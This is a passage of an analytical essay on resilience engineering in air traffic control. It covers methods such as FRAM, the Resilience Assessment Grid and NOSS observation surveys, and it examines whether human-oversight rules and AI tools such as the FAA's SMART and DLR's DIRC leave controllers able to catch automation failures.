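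Needless interventions can also make the controller's own work less safe. Turning an aircraft away from a conflict that doesn't exist can create a real one. Herrmann warns that people who trust automation too little create extra work for themselves and make the whole system perform worse. Klein and colleagues add that coordination takes time, because people have to signal, check and explain. In the Griffiths experiment, extra workload made students less likely to resolve missed conflicts. If watching the aid, correcting it and reporting the corrections add enough work, the involved design could make a controller more likely to miss the failure it was meant to reveal.

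## How can everyday work with automation be studied and measured?

A manager may want to know whether her controllers have time to watch a conflict aid, correct it and report the corrections. Incident reports are little help, because on most days there is nothing to report. To study those days, an analyst can map how the parts of the work affect one another, ask staff to rate what their organisation is able to do, or sit behind a controller and watch. Hollnagel devised the first two methods, and the third comes from the aviation industry.

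### Mapping the work with FRAM

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) treats work as a set of functions. A function is any activity whose result matters to another activity, such as giving a clearance or supplying weather information. The analyst describes each function by six aspects and usually draws it as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner. The last column below is a made-up example.

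| Aspect | What it covers | For the function "give a clearance" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The controller's plan for the aircraft |
| Output | The result | The clearance |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can begin | Radio contact with the pilot |
| Resource | What the function needs while it runs | A free frequency and the controller's attention |
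| Time | Limits on when it happens and how long it takes | The aircraft must hear it before the turn |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The procedure for that approach |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other. For example, radio contact is the output of a call between pilot and controller and a precondition for the clearance.

EUROCONTROL breaks the analysis into five steps:

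1. Decide whether to examine a past event or a future one.
2. List the functions and describe their aspects.
3. Describe how much the output of each function could vary.
4. Trace the couplings to see where variations might combine.
5. Choose responses.

Hollnagel (2012), in *Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, recommends building the model in several rounds. Analysts should roughly describe all the important functions before refining any of them, because they can't trace a coupling to a function that isn't in the model.

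The "resonance" in the name is an analogy with physics. Just as gentle pushes at the right moments can make a swing go very high, small variations in several functions may occasionally reinforce one another and make a function further along vary a lot. The method takes little else from physics, and the analyst doesn't calculate frequencies or amplitudes. Responses to the variation usually aim to damp it, but EUROCONTROL notes that they can also strengthen it where it leads to better results.

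### The warning that never reached the screen

In 2009 EUROCONTROL considered resilience engineering to be at the "feasibility stage" in air traffic management and planned a study of the minimum safe altitude warning as the first main test. Macchi, Hollnagel and Leonhard (2009), in *Resilience Engineering approach to safety assessment*, applied FRAM to the version that DFS, the German air traffic control company, was introducing. They examined the part that alerts a controller when an aircraft strays from the approach path to a runway, or is about to. DFS required that the system normally run in the background without disturbing the controller.

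The researchers built on an existing model of controllers' work. Its twelve functions, which they had identified with controllers and safety experts, closely resemble the ten in EUROCONTROL's overflight example. The researchers added five organisational functions, such as managing procedures and managing competence, and four functions for the warning.

Software does only one of those four, calculating the alerts. People do the other three. They enable the system to send alerts to controllers' screens, define blocks of airspace where it suppresses alerts, and define the transponder codes of aircraft for which it suppresses them. If nobody has enabled transmission, the software still calculates alerts, but controllers don't see them. The analysts knew by the end of the second step that this seemingly automatic safety net depends on those three human tasks.

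In the third step, the researchers rated outputs for precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise) and timing (too early, on time or too late), which gives nine possible ratings. They expected people's work to vary most. They assumed that the technology would work as designed and that the organisational functions would stay stable for the few minutes studied.

Macchi and colleagues then imagined two aircraft approaching Stuttgart. The controller gives six clearances, and the third tells the first aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet, turn right and begin its final approach. They assumed that she gives this clearance a little early, that somebody has enabled the alerts imprecisely, and that everything else people do is acceptable and on time.

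They followed the scenario through three snapshots. In the first, both aircraft are heading for the same waypoint and neither needs a warning, so the imprecise setting has no effect. In the second, the controller gives the early clearance. In the third, the software calculates an alert for the first aircraft, but the alert does not appear on her screen. This is the part of the model that matters:

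| Function | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the alert | Works as designed | An alert exists for the first aircraft |
| Enable alert transmission | Imprecise, on time | The controller doesn't see the alert |
| Give the clearance | Acceptable, too early | Data on the first aircraft come sooner than expected |
| Supply the weather | Acceptable, on time | None |
| Monitor the traffic | Acceptable, too late | She notices the danger later than she would with the warning |

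The first four ratings are assumptions, and the last one is the finding.

An engineer who listed component failures would check the radar, the processor and the display, and find all of them working. A careful engineer would also list "somebody suppresses alerts by mistake", so identifying that part of the problem does not require FRAM. But the early clearance would probably not be listed as a failure, because controllers routinely give clearances slightly early, often to be helpful. The model connects this harmless habit to a setting that someone else may have chosen, and shows that the two together can leave the controller reacting late to events.

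Macchi and colleagues did not go on to choose responses. An obvious one would be to show controllers whether the alerts are on. This is an ordinary engineering fix, typical of Safety-I, but that is not a reason to avoid using FRAM to find it.

### Would another analyst get the same answer?

Macchi and colleagues propose, "for the time being", rating a function's output as the median of the ratings of everything that feeds the function. They list three ratings that reach the monitoring function in the last snapshot. The weather is rated acceptable and on time, the data on the first aircraft acceptable but early, and the warning system's contribution imprecise but on time.

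The median of three ratings has to be one of the three, however they are ordered. But the researchers rated monitoring as "acceptable but late", which isn't any of them. They explain that a controller who gets no warning can reasonably be expected to notice the danger later. This is sensible, but it is their judgement rather than the result of the rule. A second analyst who took the median separately for precision and for timing would have got "acceptable" and "on time", and so found no risk.

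The study did not include a second team, so it could not measure agreement between analysts. It does show that analysts are likely to differ when deciding how a combination of variations would affect a person. The ratings are also only ranks, so nobody can convert "acceptable but late" into seconds of delay or a probability of collision. This will frustrate a safety manager who has to compare FRAM's findings with a numerical target.

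Analysts may also differ in which combinations they examine. Twelve of the 21 functions depend on people, and each can have any of nine ratings:

9¹² ≈ 282 billion

That number of combinations does not include variations in the technology. Macchi and colleagues worked with pencil and paper and chose two variations to try. They expected a real assessment to be more intricate. Even this small example drew on interviews and observations at the DFS control centre in Langen, and on the official safety workshop for the warning system.

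A reasonable objection to FRAM is that the analyst has to think of the variations first, so she will miss the ones nobody thinks of, which is the problem FRAM was meant to solve. A defender can reply that she needs to imagine only ordinary variations, which controllers can describe to her, whereas listing failures requires her to imagine the failures. I think this reply is fair for early clearances, which controllers know they give, but much weaker for a new kind of software error, because no controller has experienced it.

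The assumption that technology doesn't vary is a particular problem when mapping an automated decision system. In the earlier example of the conflict aid that relies on a wrong wind forecast, an analyst who follows the 2009 study would rate the aid as stable and miss the failure. She should rate the forecast, and then the aid's predictions, as imprecise but on time. Macchi and colleagues point out that people can sometimes dampen variation but technical functions cannot, so she would next look for a person who could catch the error. The pilot knows the real wind, but the controller learns it only if she asks. One possible response is to have controllers ask routinely whenever the aid has changed one aircraft's speed three times.

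The University of St Andrews page *Resilience Engineering* groups FRAM with Leveson's accident model, the basis of her method STPA, because both describe how parts of a system depend on one another rather than listing separate failures. FRAM has an advantage for studying everyday work because the analyst can begin without an accident or even a hazard, needing only time and someone willing to explain how the job is done.

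### Rating the four abilities

FRAM maps one operation in detail, while Hollnagel's questionnaire, the Resilience Assessment Grid, rates how well a whole organisation can respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. Hollnagel (2010) gives general questions for each ability in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* and expects users to rewrite them for their own work. The table shows some of his questions, shortened, alongside made-up versions for a control room with a conflict aid.

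| Ability | General question | Version for the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | How fast can we respond, and for how long? | If the aid stopped now, how soon would our neighbours stop sending traffic? |
| Monitor | How do we know that our indicators are valid? | Which signs have warned us of trouble with the aid before? |
| Anticipate | How far ahead do we look? | Who will train new controllers when those who worked without the aid retire? |
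| Learn | Do we learn from successes as well as failures? | What happened to the last correction you reported? |

People answer by choosing one of six grades: excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient or missing. Hollnagel asks them to rate how the organisation typically works rather than its recent incidents. To limit the initial effort, they can start with one grade for each ability and go into detail later. He thinks assessors need some knowledge of resilience engineering but mostly need to know the organisation well.

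He doesn't expect every organisation to have the same profile. For a fire brigade, responding matters more than anticipating, while a sales company may need both equally. He thinks most organisations put some effort into responding, but very few put serious effort into anticipating.

In *Resilience Engineering within ATM*, Ljungberg and Lundh describe testing their version of the grid on seven working controllers and operational managers at LFV, the main provider of air traffic control in Sweden. The trial left them with 22 statements for later studies. They also made a first attempt at rating the answers and drew them as a star diagram. They concluded that resilience was already a large part of everyday work at LFV, that some areas could improve, and that the method could work in the industry with some modification.

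Seven people are enough to check whether the statements make sense, but too few to measure LFV. The trial also did not compare its ratings with how LFV coped with any later disturbance.

The numbers need care too. Suppose an assessor scores the grades from 0 for missing to 5 for excellent. If four of seven people rate the response to a software failure as excellent and three rate it as deficient, the average is:

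(4 × 5 + 3 × 1) ÷ 7 = 3.3

That is close to what she would get if all seven had answered "acceptable". Averaging also counts the step from "deficient" to "unacceptable" as equal to the step from "satisfactory" to "excellent", which nothing in the questionnaire justifies. It isn't even obvious from the words that "deficient" is worse than "unacceptable".

In this example, the disagreement is more useful than the average. Asking NATS staff about response time before the 2023 failure might well have shown that they disagreed about how soon they would have to limit traffic, but it would not have revealed the flight plan that kept stopping the converter, because nobody knew about it.

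The star diagram, which has one axis for each ability, can also mislead. Readers naturally look at the size of the shape, but the size depends on the order of the axes. Suppose an organisation scores 4 for responding, 4 for monitoring, 1 for anticipating and 1 for learning. With the axes at right angles and the abilities in that order, the shape has an area of 12.5. If the two high scores are opposite each other instead, the area is 8. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers should compare the points on each axis and ignore the area.

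Some people find the questions hard to accept. *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness of nuclear power plant* describes plant staff who believed that predefined procedures could handle any anomaly and were reluctant to rely on resilient behaviour in unexpected situations. The researchers therefore changed the questionnaire. One version asked only about anomalies that might lead to a severe accident. In another, operators mainly answered the questions on responding and monitoring, while the safety staff who wrote the procedures mainly answered those on anticipating and learning.

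Dividing the questions was a practical solution that gives each group the ones it knows most about. But if operators never answer the questions on learning, the assessor may not find out that nobody acts on their reports. The reluctance was also worth recording, because people who think procedures cover everything are unlikely to prepare for a failure that no procedure covers.

The grid collects opinions. Staff may rate their organisation too favourably, and they cannot know how it would respond to something that has never happened. *RAG*, a chapter in the later book *Safety-II in Practice*, more modestly describes the results as a snapshot of how well an organisation seems to be doing. A low grade is then a reason to investigate, and a manager can repeat the questions a year later to see whether the answers have changed. The grid is a reasonable agenda for a meeting, but it would be a poor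 basis for certifying that an organisation is resilient.

Assessors can make their grades easier to check by writing down their reasons. The sample questionnaire from ARPANSA, the Australian radiation safety regulator, has a column for observations next to the ratings column. A second assessor can then see whether a low grade for learning was based on a missing procedure or on one angry interviewee. Hospitals have been fairly keen to use the grid, but a review of that work, *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, describes its applicability and usefulness there as still unclear.

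*Resilience engineering to assess risks for the air traffic management system* (2016) proposed combining the grid with Safety-I principles. This seems sensible, because people's opinion of their ability to respond is more informative alongside a record of how they actually responded.

### Watching an ordinary shift

A questionnaire depends on what people remember and are willing to report. In the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS), trained controllers watch their colleagues instead. The survey grew out of a similar programme in airline cockpits, and an international group that included regulators, air traffic control companies, the controllers' federation and the University of Texas helped to develop it. ICAO's *Estudio de la seguridad de las operaciones normales (NOSS)* (2008), the Spanish edition of the survey manual, explains how to run the survey.

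An observer sits behind or beside a controller for about an hour. She may make short notes in a small notebook, but she avoids conversation and carries no clipboard or forms, because these would make the hour less normal. Afterwards she goes somewhere else and writes an account of what happened. She codes three things in it, along with how the controller dealt with each:

- **Threats** come from outside the controller's influence and make the work harder, such as a thunderstorm, a failed radio or a pilot who turns the wrong way.
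- **Errors** are the controller's own, such as forgetting to pass on a change of altitude.
- **Undesired states** are situations with less safety margin than there should be, such as an aircraft climbing towards a level that another one is using.

Being watched at work is uncomfortable, so ICAO sets conditions to make the survey acceptable to controllers. Management and the controllers' association must both approve it, and any controller may refuse an observer without giving a reason. The observer records neither the controller's name nor the date, and managers may never use the results for discipline. In trials from 2005 to 2007, few controllers refused, some of them because colleagues had already observed them once or twice.

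Observers train for about a week. They spend two days in a classroom and two on trial observations, and on the last day an instructor discusses their reports with them. After the survey, four or five people spend up to five days checking that the observers used the codes correctly and consistently in every report.

ICAO suggests 25 to 30 observations for each group of sectors. A control centre with five groups would need 125 to 150, plus 5 to 10% to replace unusable ones. That is up to 165 hours of observation, not counting the time to write reports. The whole project takes six to nine months, and ICAO suggests repeating it every three or four years. Flight Safety Australia reports a total of about 4,500 observations, at providers in countries including Canada, Ireland, South Korea and the United States.

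### What 30 observations can show

To illustrate how to read the results, ICAO says that if 5% of controllers ignore a procedure, there may be a problem with those controllers, but if 50% ignore it, the problem is very probably the procedure. Thirty observations are enough to tell these two cases apart, but too few to show a modest improvement. If controllers ignored the procedure in 15 of 30 sessions before a change and in 12 of 30 afterwards, the difference could easily be chance.

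The survey is also much better at finding habits than at finding rare events. Assume that the sessions are independent. Something that happens in one session in ten has only a 4% chance of escaping 30 observations:

0.9³⁰ = 0.04

But suppose that a conflict aid visibly misbehaves in one session in 1,000. Even the full 150 observations would probably miss it:

0.999¹⁵⁰ = 0.86

A manager can use a survey that finds no problems to learn how controllers treat the automation while it works, for example how often they override it and whether they keep their own notes of what it has done. She shouldn't take the survey as evidence that the automation is sound.

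Agreement between observers matters here too. ICAO doesn't expect observers to catch every threat and error, and cares more about the detail of those they do catch. Its training and checking should make the coding more consistent, but a meeting cannot recover what an observer never noticed. To test for missed errors, a manager could have two observers watch the same sessions. Before the meeting, she should compare the errors they reported rather than their overall agreement. If each observer marks errors in 10 of 100 short periods and only 5 of those periods are the same, they agree on 90 of the 100 periods, but each has missed half of what the other saw.

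An observer sitting behind a controller cannot see everything that matters in supervision. When the controller accepts the aid's advice after four seconds, she may have checked it against the radar, or she may have stopped checking months ago. Both look the same to the observer, who isn't supposed to interrupt to ask. The observation form also has no date, so an analyst who later suspects a problem with one version of the software, or with one day's wind forecast, cannot pick out the sessions it affected. Leaving out the date protects controllers, so it is probably better to record the software version than to add the date.

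### Is watching normal work already Safety-II?

ICAO published the manual five years before the terms Safety-I and Safety-II reached air traffic management, but parts of it resemble Hollnagel's work. It describes how the real operation gradually drifts from its design, and how people keep it working with local adaptations and personal strategies. ICAO wants organisations to learn from the adaptations and strategies that succeed, and warns that others may move the operation too far from its design and lead to an accident.

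The forms are narrower than this philosophy. An observer trained to look for threats, errors and undesired states will record how a controller handled a thunderstorm, so the survey does capture some successes. But the observer has no obvious place to record a good habit that isn't a response to anything. When the night-shift controllers leave 8 miles between aircraft and the procedure specifies 6, she might code this as an error or see nothing to code. ICAO does recognise that some shortcuts are efficient and that managers could recommend them to others, but somebody first has to notice them under a heading meant for mistakes.

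A critic who favours Safety-II could therefore object that people learn from the survey to see variation as error. ICAO could reply that its framework covers working conditions as well as the person, and that it attributes the problem to the procedure when many people depart from it, as in the 5% and 50% example. One air traffic control company quoted in the manual reported that the framework had led it to concentrate on controlling threats rather than errors. These points address the concern about blame better than the concern about what observers overlook.

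The survey also leaves out sessions in which a reportable event occurs. The observer stops and the analysts exclude the session, since other systems already collect such events. This rule can be awkward to apply. Canada defines reportable events so broadly that an observer might see one that the controller hadn't noticed. The regulator agreed that observers need not report such events.

Because the survey excludes these sessions, nobody can use it alone to compare good outcomes with bad ones. But it does give accident investigators a figure they lack, which in the made-up example of late data entry was how often controllers entered clearances late when nothing went wrong. If observers see late entries in 9 of 30 normal sessions, an investigator has a rough estimate and a good reason not to write a rule against late entries yet. This may be the survey's most practical use for Safety-II, but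 it works only if an organisation also keeps investigating failures.

### Asking about a tool that controllers do not use yet

An organisation can't observe normal work with a tool that isn't yet in service, so before introducing one it has to ask people how they think it would change their work. Woltjer, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding work-as-done in air traffic management safety assessment and design*, turned ideas from resilience engineering into guidance for assessing such changes to air traffic management.

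In *Resilience and new technology*, Woltjer, Stefansson and Bjursten Carlsson (2024) later applied a modified version of the approach to an early prototype of an AI flight information service at LFV. Flight information is the weather, traffic and airspace news that controllers pass to pilots, often those of small aircraft. The researchers sent questionnaires to flight instructors and controllers, and held a workshop with experienced controllers who also had flying experience. They mainly asked what makes the service good today, and what would make it good if an AI tool provided it.

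They sorted the answers into eight themes, including adapting to context, understanding what users need and managing uncertainty. Controllers described their work as partly formal and partly improvised. They adapted how they spoke to the situation, chose when to pass information on, and handled information that was incomplete or possibly wrong. Some of what they did was closer to helping the pilot decide than to passing on facts. A written description of the job as "providing information" would miss most of this, and so would a developer who built a tool from it.

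Woltjer and his co-authors concluded that these skills set a high bar for the AI service, though participants also saw potential benefits in it. The themes are meant to guide further development of the tool and are not scores. Another team might well have sorted the same answers into six themes or ten, but this matters less than it would for a measurement, because a developer can use a good example whichever theme it falls under.

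The study is good evidence about what controllers do now, but weaker evidence about the tool, because the participants were predicting how people would work with an early prototype. Those predictions are work-as-imagined, even if the participants know the job.

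## Do current rules and new AI tools in air traffic control follow Safety-II?

Regulators also have to predict how people will work with tools that few controllers have used. European regulators are now writing rules for such tools. The United States has introduced an AI planning tool nationwide, and German researchers have tested a digital controller in simulators. None of these rules or tools had to follow Safety-II, but each can be checked for four features of the involved design of supervision: the supervisor can see what the software is doing and why, she can intervene before an alarm sounds, somebody keeps capacity in reserve, and the organisation learns from ordinary days as well as incidents.

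### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
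- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

As written, "unexpected performance" covers unanticipated failures. But the stated purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks, which is a Safety-I aim, and Article 14 requires few ways to intervene between reversing an output and stopping the system. In the earlier wind example, the controller wanted the aid to keep running but leave more space between aircraft. A developer could comply with Article 14 without giving her that option. The article also does not limit how much other work she has while she is monitoring for anomalies.

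Article 14 of the AI Act applies to air traffic control only indirectly, because aviation has its own EU safety law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains that Article 108 of the Act amends that law. When officials write detailed aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components, they must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. An air traffic control company will therefore mostly deal with aviation rules based on Article 14.

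The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The timing of new aviation rules for controllers depends instead on EASA's own rulemaking.

### EASA's levels and questions

EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. The regulations EASA lists for this work include those on air traffic management, controllers' licences and ground equipment.

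EASA distinguishes four levels of dividing work between people and software, and its demands depend partly on the level. The examples in the last column are made up.

| Level | What the AI does | Example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorting old radar recordings |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Highlighting two aircraft that may conflict |
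| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changing aircraft speeds while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Running a quiet sector at night |

The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the third issue of its AI Concept Paper, which gives wider guidance and also explores Level 3. EASA says that at this level the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. The involved design offers little help at Level 3, because nobody is following the traffic closely enough to notice a third speed change in five minutes.

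For the lower levels, EASA's thinking is close to the involved design in several respects. The second issue of the Concept Paper, published in 2024, has separate chapters on explaining the AI's output during operations, human-AI teaming, managing errors and managing failures. In its 2026 account for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how an organisation will detect unexpected behaviour once the system is in service.

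However, much of the framework is conventional engineering assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system should work, test it there and show that it is reliable. This is valuable because controllers do not have to catch failures that engineers have already removed. But the conflict aid with the wrong wind forecast could pass every test that used accurate forecasts, then fail without detecting that conditions had changed.

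EASA also wants the amount of testing to match the risk. It suggests that an organisation's AI tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. That makes sense when a second program repeats a calculation, but it is dangerous to count a busy person's glance as full verification, because people can rely too much on the tool.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

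The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examines this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

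Formal authority does not guarantee the third condition. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, with different help for each. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A controller who is legally allowed to restrict her aid could be in the same position if every restriction leads to an awkward conversation about delays.

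The fourth condition depends on what managers reward as well as on character. Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare payments, produced debt notices that staff were supposed to review. Staff targets favoured the number of notices over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review. This is an extreme case of the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which management pushed firmly towards efficiency.

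The EDPS also doubts that explanations always help. It describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation can make a mistake more persuasive. A controller may benefit more from seeing the wind speed her aid assumes, which she can check with a pilot, than from a fluent account of why it recommended a manoeuvre.

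The EDPS suggests two ways to keep people alert:

- **Independent checks.** Two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. The EDPS considers this suitable for air traffic control, though it uses two people's time.
- **Awareness checkpoints.** The system occasionally asks a question or presents a simulated problem. Airport security scanners already do something similar by inserting images of fictional threats among real luggage.

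Both should counter the decline in attention that Mackworth found. But they don't show a supervisor what a new kind of failure will look like, and designers can insert only the threats they have thought of.

The EDPS mainly discusses decisions about individuals, such as those on benefits and credit, and wants organisations to allow enough time for review. A control room supervisor gets more time for each aircraft mainly by having fewer aircraft or more colleagues. Spare capacity is therefore almost a fifth condition for air traffic control, because without it the supervisor may have no time to use her other powers.

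### SMART and the people downstream

The FAA's new tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is for a different kind of supervisor, the traffic manager, who plans the overall flow of flights and leaves separation to controllers. SMART combines 200 data streams on weather, flight paths, traffic flow and staffing, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. It predicts where too many flights will need the same airspace or airport, and recommends changes to schedules and routes before departure.

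In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy said such scheduling software could spot congestion 45 days ahead and suggest moving some flights by five or ten minutes. Air Space Intelligence is building SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART's purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

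People make the final decisions on SMART's recommendations. FAA staff review all of them, and local managers can accept or decline them. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, calls the traffic manager "the decider" and "the judge". SMART would probably be at Level 1 under EASA's definitions. Traffic managers have an advantage over controllers because they often have more than 3 seconds to consider a change to next week's schedule.

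SMART could create spare capacity for controllers. Suppose they can handle 15 aircraft entering a sector every 15 minutes, and 18 are due in one 15-minute period and 10 in the next. Delaying four flights would leave 14 in each period, one below the limit. But ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that the FAA also hopes the tool will increase capacity. The law of stretched systems suggests that airlines will use any capacity it adds.

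Now suppose the forecast misses a storm and the controllers can take only 10 aircraft in the second period. They could have just managed the original schedule, but the revised one brings them four aircraft too many because a traffic manager accepted a recommendation hours earlier. The controllers may never have seen that recommendation.

One of the FAA's main reassurances is only partly convincing. Bryan Bedford, who heads the agency, told a House subcommittee on 1 December 2026 that SMART runs separately from the systems controllers use, and that controllers keep their authority over separation. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports both statements. Running SMART separately should keep a fault in it from corrupting a radar screen, which matters a good deal after the NATS failure, but SMART's mistakes can still affect the traffic that reaches controllers.

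Controllers would be well placed to recognise those mistakes, but their union had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. The union told NPR that it therefore could not comment on how the tool would affect its members (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, WWNO, 2026). Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, argued against the FAA that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, aviation unions should be confirming it, but they were doing the opposite.

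### A 90-day trial that went national on day 50

The FAA started using SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. Don Beyer, who represents the district that includes one of them, objected that his constituents were being used as "guinea pigs". Duffy promised to "slow roll" the system. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that handle cruising aircraft on 10 November, day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period. They asked what performance data justified this and how the FAA was measuring the reliability and use of SMART's recommendations.

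Bedford replied at the hearing that airlines and others had wanted to test SMART on routes outside the capital region. This reason has some merit, because a tool meant to manage flights across the country needs testing on long routes. But when a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none and said that SMART was separate from controllers' systems and that a safety officer was working with the team.

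He gave an example of what SMART might achieve. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Washington had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route the flights around the storm. That may be true, but one past storm cannot show how often SMART's forecasts will be wrong, or whether traffic managers will notice when they are.

The acceptance rate would not settle that either. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed, in 95% of cases, an algorithm that assesses domestic violence risk. A rate like that could mean the tool is excellent or nobody is checking it. The FAA would learn more by having traffic managers write down their own plan before they see SMART's on a sample of days, then comparing both plans with the actual weather and traffic. It could start on ordinary days, without waiting for an incident.

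Dave Riley, a retired controller, thinks SMART may be useful but will do little about the shortage of controllers, which forces many of them to work overtime. A better schedule can reduce the peaks in their work, but it doesn't add rested staff to help when the schedule turns out to be wrong.

### The German digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further with its Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), which can carry out some of a human controller's tasks itself. The two can change who does what as they work, which is closer to Level 2 by EASA's definitions. In simulations, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026).

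DLR involved its future users much earlier than the FAA did. The project's partners included the international controllers' federation, EASA and the German and Austrian air traffic control companies. Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, described workshops held in 2023 and 2024 to evaluate the design against requirements. The researchers concluded that trust depends on suitable training, a gradual introduction and clear information about what the AI can and cannot do.

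DLR may have tested what happens when DIRC fails, but its announcement includes no results. The 25% figure is for a team in which DIRC is working. Someone deciding whether to use DIRC also needs to know how quickly a controller notices that it has stopped performing its tasks or is performing them badly, and how much traffic she can then manage.

The second number could be much lower than the sector's normal limit. Two controllers usually share a sector, and DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents DIRC as a way to let one controller run it. Suppose the limit is 12 aircraft for two controllers, and one could safely handle 8 alone. Traffic 25% above the limit would be 15 aircraft. If DIRC fails, the single controller has 7 aircraft too many, rather than the 3 that two controllers would have, and each one prolongs the takeover in the earlier calculation.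 She also has no colleague who might notice the failure first or take some of the aircraft.

DIRC could still make the work safer on other days. It doesn't get tired, and it might catch a slip that a second person would miss. A provider could also use DIRC in a sector that keeps both controllers, or without raising the traffic limit.

The financial case for DIRC works against keeping spare capacity for failures. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* estimates that air traffic control constraints, particularly staff shortages, cost airlines in Europe about €1.9 billion a year through delays, and that employing controllers costs about €2.9 billion. Much of the saving would have to come from handling more flights with the same staff or the same flights with fewer staff, and either would take up the capacity needed to handle a failure.

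### The missing reserve

In the table, "undocumented" refers to the official statements and press accounts described above, so a feature may exist without appearing in them.

| | Seeing what the software does | Intervening early | Spare capacity | Learning from ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Required | Required, but partial options are not | Not required | Not required, though the Act separately requires event logs |
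| EASA's guidance | Included, to suit the risk | Override and recovery included | No direct question in the 2026 account | Monitoring in service, mainly for problems |
| SMART | Shared data and forecasts, but reasons for a recommendation undocumented | Staff can decline recommendations | Could create some, but no documented rule protects it | Validation under way, with no benchmark named at the hearing |
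| DIRC | A stated aim, but details undocumented | People and DIRC can reallocate tasks, but override undocumented | Extra traffic may use it up | Workshops during design, but plans for use in service undocumented |

Spare capacity is covered least well, partly because rules on AI deal mostly with the product and its developer, while spare capacity depends on the sector limits and rosters that air traffic control companies set. A developer can demonstrate that a controller is able to switch off the aid, but no one has to check how many aircraft she would be handling at the time.

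Before the company raises a traffic limit, aviation regulators could require it to state, for each sector, how much traffic its staff can handle without the tool, how they would reduce traffic to that level and how long that would take. This would not help anyone notice a failure, but a plan of this kind helped NATS keep aircraft safe in 2023.

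## Can training and testing prepare operators for failures nobody has described?

An air traffic controller with few aircraft to handle still has to notice when her conflict aid goes wrong and work out why. Trainers cannot rehearse a failure that nobody has described, but they can give trainees practice at being surprised and then test whether it helps them with a problem they have never seen. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots, who already train in simulators where an instructor can safely make almost anything fail.

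### Emergencies that pilots knew were coming

Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, and regulations make the scenarios fairly predictable. In 2013 Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this preparation by giving airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator three emergencies that every airline pilot practises: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Nearly all the pilots responded well and in much the same way when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were worse and varied a lot between pilots when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

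These pilots knew the procedures, but their routine checks had not shown whether they could recognise, without a hint, when to use one.

Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, saw something similar in pilots who met an unexpected stall. She told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios may be "brittle", a word Woods applies to whole systems. One pilot said he had pictured a different task and had to change his frame of mind quickly when the stall came. Landman said her study showed that ignoring surprise was dangerous, but that it was still unclear how to train for it.

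### Thirty minutes of practice

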